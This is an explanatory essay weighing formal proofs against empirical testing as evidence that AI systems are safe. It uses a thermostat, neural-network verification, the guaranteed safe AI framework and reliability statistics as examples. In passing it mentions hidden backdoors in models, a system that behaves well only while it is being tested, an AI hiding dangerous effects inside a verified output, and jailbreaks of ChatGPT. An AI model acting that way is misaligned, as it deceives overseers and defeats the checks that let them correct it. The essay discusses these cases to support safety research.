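# Formal proof and empirical evidence for AI systems too complex to describe mathematically, and when incomplete knowledge counts as progress

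## What a proof, a test and a guarantee each establish

Formal verification uses deduction to prove that a mathematical description of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Engineers apply it to aircraft controllers, medical devices and other products whose failure can kill, and researchers would like to extend it to artificial intelligence. This is hard because many AI systems are neural networks, programs whose working rules no person wrote. The other main source of knowledge about such systems is empirical evidence, which people gather by running them, in a laboratory or in use, and recording what happens.

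Some researchers hold that nobody should deploy a powerful AI system without a mathematical guarantee. Others hold that no proof can cover a large network acting among people, so knowledge of it has to come from observation and will stay partial. The dispute is over what anyone can guarantee about such a system, and how much knowledge is worth when it falls short of a guarantee.

Few participants in this debate argue for proof alone or testing alone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that the most capable systems need more than tests, but they accept safety arguments based on empirical evidence, theory or both. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop attended by many specialists in control and formal methods, acknowledges that testing gives no formal guarantee but still calls it crucial.

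### A thermostat on trial

A room thermostat is a small enough program to show what each kind of evidence establishes. Its controller turns the heater on when the thermometer reading drops below a lower trigger and off when the reading passes an upper one. *DesCert* (2022), a report on developing software together with the evidence for certifying it, uses this program as its motivating example. In *HyLTL* (2013), a paper on a logic for machines that mix switching with continuous change, the temperature x falls at a rate of 0.2x with the heater off and changes at a rate of 30 − 0.2x with it on. The heater in that paper comes on below 19 degrees, and the room should stay between 15 and 25. For this example, we also measure time in hours and set the upper trigger at 21 degrees.

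A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "the room should stay between 15 and 25 degrees." A room that starts at 30 degrees violates this specification immediately, and as *DesCert* points out, no controller can prevent that, because a heater cannot cool. So the specification must also limit the starting temperature, for example to between 19 and 21 degrees.

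A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the specification. Suppose a technician starts the room at 20 degrees, watches for an evening, and sees the temperature vary between 18.6 and 21.4. She knows that the thermostat met its specification from that starting temperature on that evening. Strictly, she doesn't know whether it will do so on other evenings, such as one a month later when a counter in the software overflows. A failed test establishes more, because a single evening at 26 degrees, if measured correctly, shows that the thermostat does not meet its specification.

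The technician needs statistics to draw conclusions about the evenings nobody watches. Suppose she picks 1,000 evenings at random from all the evenings on which people use the thermostat, and finds no failures. If the thermostat failed on a fraction p of evenings, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent evenings would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 evenings, that chance drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.3 per cent. So either the failure rate is lower than that, or she had an unlikely run of luck. This conclusion assumes that the distribution of inputs will stay roughly the same, with cold snaps, open windows and other conditions occurring about as often as they did in her sample.

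In a similar example, Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. "Probably" is generous, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without one. At 95 per cent confidence, the test supports an upper bound of about three failures per million miles. They add that the inference may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. That would be a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it meets in use.

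### What the proof needs

A proof requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of a system's surroundings and of how the system's actions change them. The technician could do without one. For the thermostat, the two rates describe the room, but the thermometer and the wiring need describing too. In *DesCert*, the thermometer takes a sample every tenth of a second, the message to the controller takes up to another tenth, and the controller acts twice a second, so about 0.7 seconds can pass between a temperature crossing a trigger and the heater responding. We also assume that the thermometer is never wrong by more than half a degree.

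The proof is short. The room cannot reach 25 degrees without first passing 21.5. Above 21.5 every reading exceeds 21, so the controller switches off the heater within 0.7 seconds. Between 15 and 25 degrees the room never warms faster than 27 degrees an hour, so it warms by at most about 0.005 degrees in that time and never passes 21.51. The same reasoning shows that the temperature never falls below 18.49.

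This argument covers every evening that the world model allows, infinitely many of them, which no amount of observation could do. It also shows how much slack the design has, since the delay could grow to more than seven minutes before the argument failed. But it covers only what the model allows, so if a previous owner fitted a bigger heater, or a curtain now hangs over the thermometer, one of its premises is false. *DesCert* states the whole claim as an implication: the models of the world, the room, the sensor, the heater and the operator, together with the behaviour of the controller, imply the requirement. Deduction establishes that implication, but someone still has to measure the heater to check that its model is accurate.

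A proof can depend on its assumptions more than a reader notices. *Differential Hoare Logics and Refinement Calculi for Hybrid Systems with Isabelle/HOL* (2019) contains a thermostat proof that a computer checked step by step. The proof assumes a standard law of cooling and a heater strong enough to push the room past its upper bound. Its model also includes a guard, a condition that lets the temperature change only until it would reach a bound, by which point the controller must already have had its next turn. The theorem holds for any maximum interval between readings, even a week, because the model excludes every case in which the room gets too cold while the controller waits. The proof is correct, but someone who read only its conclusion would badly misjudge what it covers.

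A world model need not be exact, though. The argument about 21.51 degrees used the heating equation only to set an upper limit on how fast the room warms, so it works for any room that warms no faster than that. A simplified description that includes every behaviour of the real system, and possibly more, is called a sound overapproximation. Much of the practical skill in verification is finding one simple enough to reason about and tight enough to prove something useful.

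In machine learning, "world model" often has a different meaning. It refers to a component that predicts the consequences of actions, typically one that has learned to do so from data. Yu (2026) surveys the safety of these predictors in *Towards Safe World Models* and warns that accurate prediction alone does not make them safe. Such a predictor could replace a written description in a proof, but it would be a weak foundation. On the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use to rank world models, a trained black-box simulator is one step above having no model.

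### Guarantees, and the methods that produce them

A guarantee is a statement proved for every case a model allows, under stated assumptions. It may be absolute, like the ceiling of 21.51 degrees, or it may bound a probability. If the world model included a daily chance that the thermometer sticks, a proof might conclude that the room leaves its bounds on at most one day in ten thousand. That figure would resemble the technician's 0.3 per cent, but she got hers by counting evenings. The guarantee is deduced from the model, so it is only as good as the model's assumed chance of sticking.

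A proof method is sound if everything it declares proved is true of the model, and complete if it can prove everything that is true of the model. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, since a checker that rejected every design would be sound.

The thermostat shows how a reasonable method can be sound but incomplete. Suppose the delay grows to eight minutes. A method that uses only the ceiling of 27 degrees an hour has to allow for a rise of 3.6 degrees above 21.5, which takes the room past 25, so it cannot certify the design. But the room warms more slowly as it gets hotter, and solving the equation gives a peak of about 24.9, so the design is safe in the model even though the method cannot prove it. Engineers often accept this kind of error because certifying an unsafe design is worse. However, participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* worried that overapproximating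 worst cases could make systems so cautious that they become less safe.

All of this is verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification was the right one. A thermostat in a warm hallway can hold 20 degrees at its thermometer, as specified, while the bedroom is at 12. No proof about the controller will reveal this problem, because that would require a mathematical description of what the occupants need, which nobody has. Somebody has to ask the occupants or check the bedroom in person.

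Formulas need this scrutiny as much as wishes do. The condition printed in *DesCert* for keeping the room above its lower bound becomes easier to satisfy as the delay grows, which is backwards, because the surrounding reasoning needs the delay to be short. A prover given this formula as its specification would check it as printed. *DesCert* itself notes that requirements for even so simple a system "can be quite subtle".

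### A program nobody wrote

The thermostat's two triggers are rules that a person chose and can explain, but a neural network has no such rules. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a network as a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Every unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

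In one of Bollig's examples, a network with weights set by hand takes two numbers and has three ReLU units, which compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂ and replace any negative result with zero. Adding the first two results and subtracting the third gives the larger input, and a line of algebra proves that it always does. Bollig also gives a network of the same shape with weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns roughly the larger number in three tests, giving 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. But those tests all use positive numbers, and for −5 and −3 the arithmetic gives 0.07 instead of roughly −3.

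In practice the weights come from training. An algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with examples of correct outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A manufacturer could train a network this way to control the heater using the temperature, the hour and the weather forecast. The engineers would choose the examples and the training procedure, and they could read every weight afterwards. But they would not have written a rule for when the heater comes on, and they could not easily derive one from the weights. Bollig's second network has thirteen adjustable numbers, while networks in use can have millions and large language models have far more.

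### Three senses of "too complex"

A network is a definite calculation, so its size or strangeness does not by itself put it beyond mathematics. People who call an AI system too complex to describe mathematically may be referring to any of three obstacles, and solving one may not solve the others.

Sometimes nobody can state the property to be proved in mathematical terms. A correct animal classifier labels a picture of a dog as a dog, but to verify that, someone would first have to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show dogs. Bollig observes that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Similarly, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother. It is also hard to define mathematically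 what it means for a chatbot to "never give harmful advice". Other properties of such systems can be written as formulas, for example that small changes to an image do not change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's sex.

Sometimes the property is clearly defined, but checking it takes too much computation. Each ReLU unit either passes its sum on or returns zero, so three units have at most eight combinations of states, and a checker can go through them all. Three hundred units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. For feed-forward ReLU networks, in which numbers pass through the layers once, Bollig shows that an algorithm can in principle check any property expressed in a broad mathematical language, though this may take longer than anyone can wait. Faster computers and better methods help with this obstacle, but not with defining a property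 that depends on what counts as a dog.

A system's surroundings can also be hard to describe. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) covers a safety mechanism for self-parking cars that needed a model of pedestrians. The model draws walking speeds from separate normal distributions for adults, elderly people and children, and the thesis describes the difficulty of making it accurate while keeping the computation small enough to finish. A proof from such a model holds for people who move as the model describes. Even for the thermostat, *DesCert* needs a separate premise about the operator, who can do little more than press a switch and choose a temperature. An AI system that advises, persuades or trades with people needs a far richer premise about how they will respond, and its own presence may change their response.

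## The case for requiring formal guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take the boldest version of this position in *Provably safe systems*. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to surpass the best humans at tasks such as hacking, persuasion and proving theorems. They argue that people should deploy it only as software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and that computer hardware should be built to run nothing else. They think no other approach can guarantee human control. They would first secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the processors that run AI and the factories that make them.

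Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, ask for less. They would require developers to demonstrate safety only above some threshold of risk or capability, and they accept several kinds of guarantee. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what systems do. In *Position*, a paper for a 2025 workshop on AI governance, Singh and Chawla argue more generally that these methods justify more trust than intuition, benchmarks or hunting for bugs. They would use them to prove properties of trained networks, steer training towards safe behaviour and explain what networks do.

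Put together, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Tests cover only a sample of the situations a system can meet.
2. A capable system, or a person attacking one, can find dangerous situations that the tests missed.
3. Developers of other dangerous technologies have to show in advance, with numbers, that the risk is low enough.
4. Engineers can design systems so that it is possible to prove things about them.
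5. People can check a proof cheaply, even if they don't trust whoever or whatever wrote it.
6. Therefore, developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide formal guarantees before deploying them.

### What tests miss

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a billion. A tester who tries a million random prompts has about a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the problem. The flaw may be tolerable if users also find such prompts only by chance. But an attacker searches for prompts that work, and can reuse and publish any that he finds. So testers can't use the failure rate on random prompts to work out the failure rate under attack.

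Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had evaluated it for several months. They also cite work showing that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, notes that even Go programs far stronger than any human player have surprising failure modes, which opponents found by searching for them.

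The system itself might also be the adversary. If it can recognise tests, it could behave well during them and differently afterwards, and running more tests would not reveal this.

These examples show that testing can miss serious failures, but not how often it does. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that adversarial testing, in which testers search for failures, supports stronger conclusions than random sampling. But they worry that an attacker may be better at searching than the testers were.

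### Numbers before deployment

Regulators already make the developers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices meet strict safety standards. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. They credit a deeper theory of civil engineering, though better materials and inspections presumably helped. With quantified assessments, a regulator can set a limit on how often accidents of each size may happen.

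Engineers can estimate an accident rate without waiting for accidents to happen. If a car has two sensors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. This deduction assumes independence, which is false if fog blinds both sensors.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before selling it. But the evidence for a drug comes mostly from clinical trials, which test it on a sample of people, so the precedent supports asking for quantitative evidence more than for proofs.

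The case for a requirement also depends on what developers can currently provide. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes risk bounds like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors as a goal, but concludes that existing methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models. In an abstract for PLDI (2026), a programming languages conference, a keynote speaker is more optimistic, claiming to certify properties such as the security of generated code and the risk of catastrophic conversations, with results that generalise better than benchmarks do. Even so, requiring a full proof of safety today would in effect ban the most capable systems. Tegmark and Omohundro might accept that, since they want nobody to deploy AGI without a proof.

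### Designing systems for proof

A common objection to requiring formal guarantees appeals to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, so no verifier can give a correct yes or no answer about such a property for every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a researcher whose intuition is that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is probably impossible.

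Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a general method that works for all programs, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. It is easy to prove, for example, that a loop that counts to ten will stop. An engineer can write programs in a style that makes such proofs possible and reject any program she cannot prove safe. This method is sound but incomplete, so she will also reject some safe programs.

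She can even use a neural network this way without proving anything about the network. Suppose a trained network runs the heater from the earlier example, but a small program between them switches the heater off whenever the thermometer reads above 21 degrees, switches it on below 19, and otherwise leaves the heater under the network's control. The proof that the room never passes 21.51 degrees still holds, because it doesn't depend on what the controller does between 19 and 21 degrees, and it stays the same length even if the network has a billion weights.

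Dalrymple and colleagues build their framework around a verifier that must approve an AI system's outputs before they affect the world. This approach can also help with properties that nobody knows how to define. Engineers can define a collision mathematically, and so state what a car must avoid, even though they can't define which images contain a pedestrian. They still need an assumption about how often the vision system misses people. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a description of an AI system's surroundings may be simpler than its neural network, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

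Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and replace most deployed networks with ordinary software. They argue that networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that once a network has learned a method, other software could carry it out just as efficiently. AI tools would extract the method from the network, rewrite it as code and prove the code correct. This is easy to imagine for a network that has learned to sort a list, one of their examples, but much harder for one that recognises faces.

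They acknowledge that an AI may need to reach AGI level before it can turn its own knowledge into code, and that by then it may be too late. They hope that separate tools for examining networks will make this possible sooner. In a 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that the fraction of a network's knowledge that people can extract grows as the network becomes more intelligent. If he is right, more capable systems would be easier to control in this respect.

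The halting problem does not stop people from building provable systems, though such systems may not be able to do everything people want from AI. Dalrymple, who directs research on these methods for the British funding agency ARIA, concedes that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible. He suggests using such an AI to write specifications and then solutions that people can certify.

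### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Finding a proof can take a huge search, but a checker only has to compare each line with the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker with about 300 lines of code for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. It runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

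A person can use a proof written by an AI she does not trust, because a proof checker will reject an invalid proof, even one the AI supplied deliberately. The AI may still fail to find a proof. If the checker is correct and the axioms are consistent, no AI, however intelligent, can get it to accept a proof of a contradiction. People need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof.

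Tegmark and Omohundro also explain why the search for a proof might become manageable. If finding a proof of length 2n means searching 2²ⁿ possibilities, splitting the proof into two halves reduces the search to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, the number falls from about a trillion to about two million. This reduction depends on a person or an AI finding a good intermediate statement at which to split the proof.

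Even when a proof is easy to check, people still have to trust the hardware and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, lists the worry that a highly intelligent AI could hide dangerous effects inside a solution that passes verification. A correct proof rules out only the effects that the specification prohibits, so the people writing the specification would have to anticipate the dangerous ones.

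### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover all the system's future effects that are relevant to the specification. The verifier establishes how well the system, or a particular output, satisfies the specification in that model.

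One example is an AI that translates software from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is a medical assistant, which needs a model of the human body and a specification that requires precise diagnosis and effective treatment. Both examples use the same three components, but the translator is much closer to what engineers can already verify.

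The authors grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Above black-box simulators, the scale for world models includes machine-generated models that people test against accepted science, models that experts have fully audited, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law. The top level uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a way to move learned models up such a scale. An agent would learn a model that predicts its surroundings while building a symbolic abstraction of them that people can analyse formally. The error between the model and the abstraction would be measurable.

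Specifications range from none at all, through the opinions of human judges and instructions in ordinary language that an AI interprets, to handwritten formal rules for limited properties. The highest level would encode everything that humans might want in every context. The scale for verifiers has eleven levels:

| Verifier level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
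| 1–2 | Runs improvised tests, then standard tests that allow comparisons between systems |
| 3–5 | Generates many varied tests automatically, at the higher levels adapting them to the system's responses and internal states |
| 6–7 | Samples in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever, at level 7 looking first where trouble is likely |
| 8 | Also bounds how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
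| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero in the world model |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Under the guaranteed safe AI framework, a verifier must reach at least level 8 to provide strong guarantees. But the framework's definition of guaranteed safe AI also admits asymptotic guarantees, which ensure only that an estimate will approach the right answer as the computation continues. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that nobody can fully trust such an estimate at any given moment, because the computation may not yet have found some group of failures. Regulators should therefore ask which level a developer means by "guaranteed".

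### Why a guarantee can allow some risk

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of these proposals, Andrew Dickson takes most advocates to believe that they can guarantee a failure rate of zero for complex AI software in the physical world. His reading has some basis. Tegmark (2023) said in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about his work with Omohundro, that he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics".

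In the broader framework, however, the specification may itself include a probability of harm, as Martinez Suñe points out in a reply to Dickson. It could require, for example, that the probability of a system causing a fatal accident be at most one in a million per year. If a verifier proved that a system met this requirement, the system could still kill someone without the proof being wrong. Even Tegmark and Omohundro include proofs that the probability of bad outcomes is below a limit among the problems they want researchers to solve.

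When a verifier proves that the probability of failure is zero, the result applies to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for carrying it over to reality. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even with a perfect proof, a one in 10,000 chance of model error per step lowers this bound to about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps and 37 per cent over 10,000.

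This is one reason to verify a system for a short period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. The proposal also includes monitoring systems in use for signs that the world model is wrong, with a simpler controller ready to take over.

### What Gödel's completeness theorem covers

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that every safety property that holds has a proof, so if a property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. They base this on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems, and on the fact that computers have only finitely many states.

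By Gödel's completeness theorem, if a statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true in every model of a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. A "model" here is any structure in which the axioms are true, whether or not it resembles the real world. The system that somebody built corresponds to only one of those models.

Suppose the axioms for a thermostat leave out how long its heater takes to respond. The real thermostat's heater responds within 0.7 seconds, so the room stays below 25 degrees. But the axioms are equally true of a thermostat whose heater takes an hour to respond and overheats the room. Therefore, no one can prove the 25-degree limit from these axioms, even though the limit holds for the real thermostat. An attacker cannot exploit this, because the slow thermostat is only a possibility that the axioms don't rule out.

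Adding the response time to the axioms fixes that example, but other cases are harder to fix. Suppose a program works through all possible proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic and sounds an alarm if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the alarm will never sound. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the alarm will stay silent. Stronger axioms can prove it, but the same problem arises for a program that searches for contradictions in those axioms.

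This program would need unlimited memory, so Tegmark and Omohundro's point about finite states answers it. Given a complete description of a finite machine and its inputs, a proof can list every state the machine can reach and show that none is unsafe. This argument doesn't need the completeness theorem. But it has little practical use, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A much shorter proof may exist, but this isn't guaranteed. The list also covers only the machine, and many of the safety properties people care about depend on its surroundings too.

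An attacker also can't always exploit a possible violation. Anyone could in principle forge a digital signature by guessing the secret key, but with a good key this would take far more guesses than any computer can make. People reasonably rely on such signatures even though it is strictly false that nobody can forge them. Tegmark and Omohundro's own design uses them.

A weaker claim is more plausible. If a complex system's developers cannot explain why it should be safe, that is a reason to suspect it isn't. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers always have an argument for why their code is correct, and such an argument is often a good start on a formal proof. The claim is a sensible generalisation about engineering, but it does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

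### Theorems with imperfect assumptions

A more modest defence of theorems is that they provide evidence even when their assumptions are uncertain. If some assumptions imply that a system is safe, the system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to be true. Suppose an engineer is 60 per cent confident that a system is safe and 95 per cent confident in the assumptions. After checking the proof, she should be at least 95 per cent confident in the system's safety. If she were only 50 per cent confident in the assumptions, this reasoning would not help her much. Long lists of assumptions also weaken the result, since twenty assumptions that are each 99 per cent likely may be only 80 per cent likely to all be true.

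It is less clear how to treat an assumption that everyone knows is false. Suppose a researcher proves that an AI system will always accept correction from its operators if the world obeys Newton's laws. The world does not obey them exactly, so the calculation above gives her no assurance. The proof is still good evidence if the small differences between Newton's physics and real physics hardly affect the system, but she would need to argue for that separately.

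Some theorems are less sensitive to such errors than others. The thermostat proof's conclusion still holds when the delay is hundreds of times longer than the proof assumes. But a theorem about how a network learns might assume that each adjustment to the weights is infinitely small. In real training the adjustments are small but finite, and near the boundary between two outcomes, a single adjustment can cross to the wrong side. Training then produces a network quite unlike the one in the theorem.

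A researcher who notices this can try to prove the result for every jump below a certain size. If she succeeds, she has replaced the false assumption with one that might be true, and she can measure the jumps to find out. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

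## The case for empirical evidence, and how much testing can show

People often act on patterns they cannot yet explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and engineers ran steam engines for over a century before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them. Researchers who favour empirical methods want to treat AI the same way, by measuring how systems behave, finding reliable patterns, and acting on them without waiting for a theory.

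Long experience is not enough for this. Doctors also bled patients for about two thousand years, convinced that it helped, but they rarely compared those patients with similar patients they had not bled.

### Handwashing before germ theory

In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital, could compare deaths in its two maternity clinics. The hospital sent women to one or the other depending on the day they arrived. Medical students trained in the first clinic and midwives in the second. According to figures Semmelweis published in 1861, 1,989 mothers died after 20,042 births in the first clinic between 1841 and 1846, or 9.9 per cent. In the second, 691 died after 17,791 births, or 3.9 per cent. Most of these deaths were from childbed fever.

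Semmelweis ruled out several explanations. Overcrowding could not be the cause, because the second clinic was often more crowded. Women gave birth in different positions in the two clinics, but changing the position in the first made no difference. Then in 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the mothers' bodies. Doctors and students went straight from autopsies to the first clinic, while the midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors and students were carrying something from the corpses, and in May he made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime.

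The death rate among mothers in the first clinic fell from 18.3 per cent in April to 2.2 per cent in June. In 1848, 45 mothers died there after 3,556 births, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as in the second clinic. Even at 6.9 per cent, the lowest yearly rate of the previous six years, about 245 would have died.

Nobody had yet shown that bacteria cause the fever, and many doctors rejected the result, partly because it did not fit the medical theories of the time. If this one clinic had been required to wait for an explanation before acting, about 200 more people would have died there each year.

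But Semmelweis's knowledge had gaps, and one of them led to deaths. In October 1847, staff examined a woman with a festering cancer, washed only with soap, and then examined twelve other patients, eleven of whom died. Semmelweis had tested a rule about contamination from corpses, so he didn't foresee that staff could also carry infection from living patients. Afterwards he had them disinfect their hands between patients too.

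Handwashing was also easier to test than AI is. It took little effort, so little would have been lost if it had failed, and deaths were common enough for a few months of counting to show the change. The developers of a system that could cause a catastrophe can't count catastrophes and adjust, so they can learn by trial and error only if smaller failures with the same causes come first. This may well happen, since a system that learns to work against its operators will probably be bad at it at first, and people could notice. But a system might pursue something that merely resembles what people want, and the difference might not show until the system is capable enough to exploit it. Much of the disagreement over trial and error is about which of these patterns to expect.

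### When a realistic proof is out of reach

In complicated environments, a researcher who insists on proof often has to choose between proving nothing and proving something from unrealistic assumptions. In 1831 a suspension bridge at Broughton, near Manchester, collapsed after soldiers marching in step set it swinging. Even if its engineer had correctly proved that it could carry their weight when they stood still, it would have fallen when they marched. If he had accounted for rhythmic loads, he could not have proved the bridge safe.

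An advocate of proof can reply that the failed attempt would have been useful because it would have shown the engineer where the bridge was weak. And a proof that covered every force up to a certain size, at every rhythm, would have covered marching soldiers even if the engineer had never thought of them. This is a good reply for bridges, but nobody knows what the corresponding list of forces would be for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

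It also matters when a method will be ready. Suppose that tests available today would catch 90 per cent of dangerous systems, while a method of proof would catch all of them but has only an even chance of being ready in time. Relying on proof alone would then catch 50 per cent on average. If developers can be made to wait for the method of proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro want, it would catch more than the tests.

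Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues for putting more effort into methods other than formal verification in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library that tests programs by generating random inputs and checking a stated property on each. A programmer could use it to check that Bollig's trained network returns roughly the larger of two numbers, and would soon see the network fail on the negative inputs that the three hand-picked tests missed. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it.

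He argues first that nobody can usefully reason about model weights, since even a small model has a few billion of them. Researchers can simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but rounding causes real faults, so he considers the resulting conclusions irrelevant. This objection applies to proofs about the network itself, not to proofs about a short program that overrides it, like the one that switches off the heater above 21 degrees.

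His second argument is that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He cites Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that what they make is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of human DNA and RNA does, and he thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He prefers threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong, how it would happen and what would stop it. For a synthesis machine, the safeguards might include comparing each order with the sequences of known pathogens and checking who the customer is.

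Threat modelling also depends on assumptions about the world, and people often leave them unwritten. The screening in this example would miss an uncatalogued pathogen. But a threat modeller can start with the worst hazards and make progress on each one, whereas a proof of safety establishes nothing until it covers every effect the specification mentions.

Finally, Hatfield-Dodds argues against using AI only to write verified software. He supports such software, but expects machine learning to outperform it on the tasks that suit machine learning best, and so expects people to keep deploying neural networks. He also thinks a tool can easily be turned into an agent, because a user can repeatedly ask it which action would be best and send each answer to a robot.

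### What a run without failures shows

The technician's reasoning about her 1,000 evenings gives a general rule. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n. This is because, when the failure rate p is small, the chance of n trials without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

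Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in their 2016 RAND Corporation study, *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, and a fleet twice as safe only about a 22 per cent chance.

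More common harms are much easier to measure. Reported injuries occur about 77 times per 100 million miles, so the same fleet would need fewer than four million miles without an injury, which it could drive in about two months.

Civil aviation requires far more than this. A common standard for a critical system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

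Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing a single copy would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also examined several ways to shorten the test.

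One way to predict a program's reliability is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first fix and below 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

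Engineers can also have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli show that engineers would have to test for just as long as before to establish that joint failures are rare enough.

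Faster testing helps some systems. Butler and Finelli estimate an expected test time of about 16 months for a program that receives only one input a day in use, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Testing at that speed saves no time for a flight controller that takes ten inputs a second in use. AI developers may have an advantage, because they could run a million copies of a model at once and accumulate three billion hours of testing in about four months.

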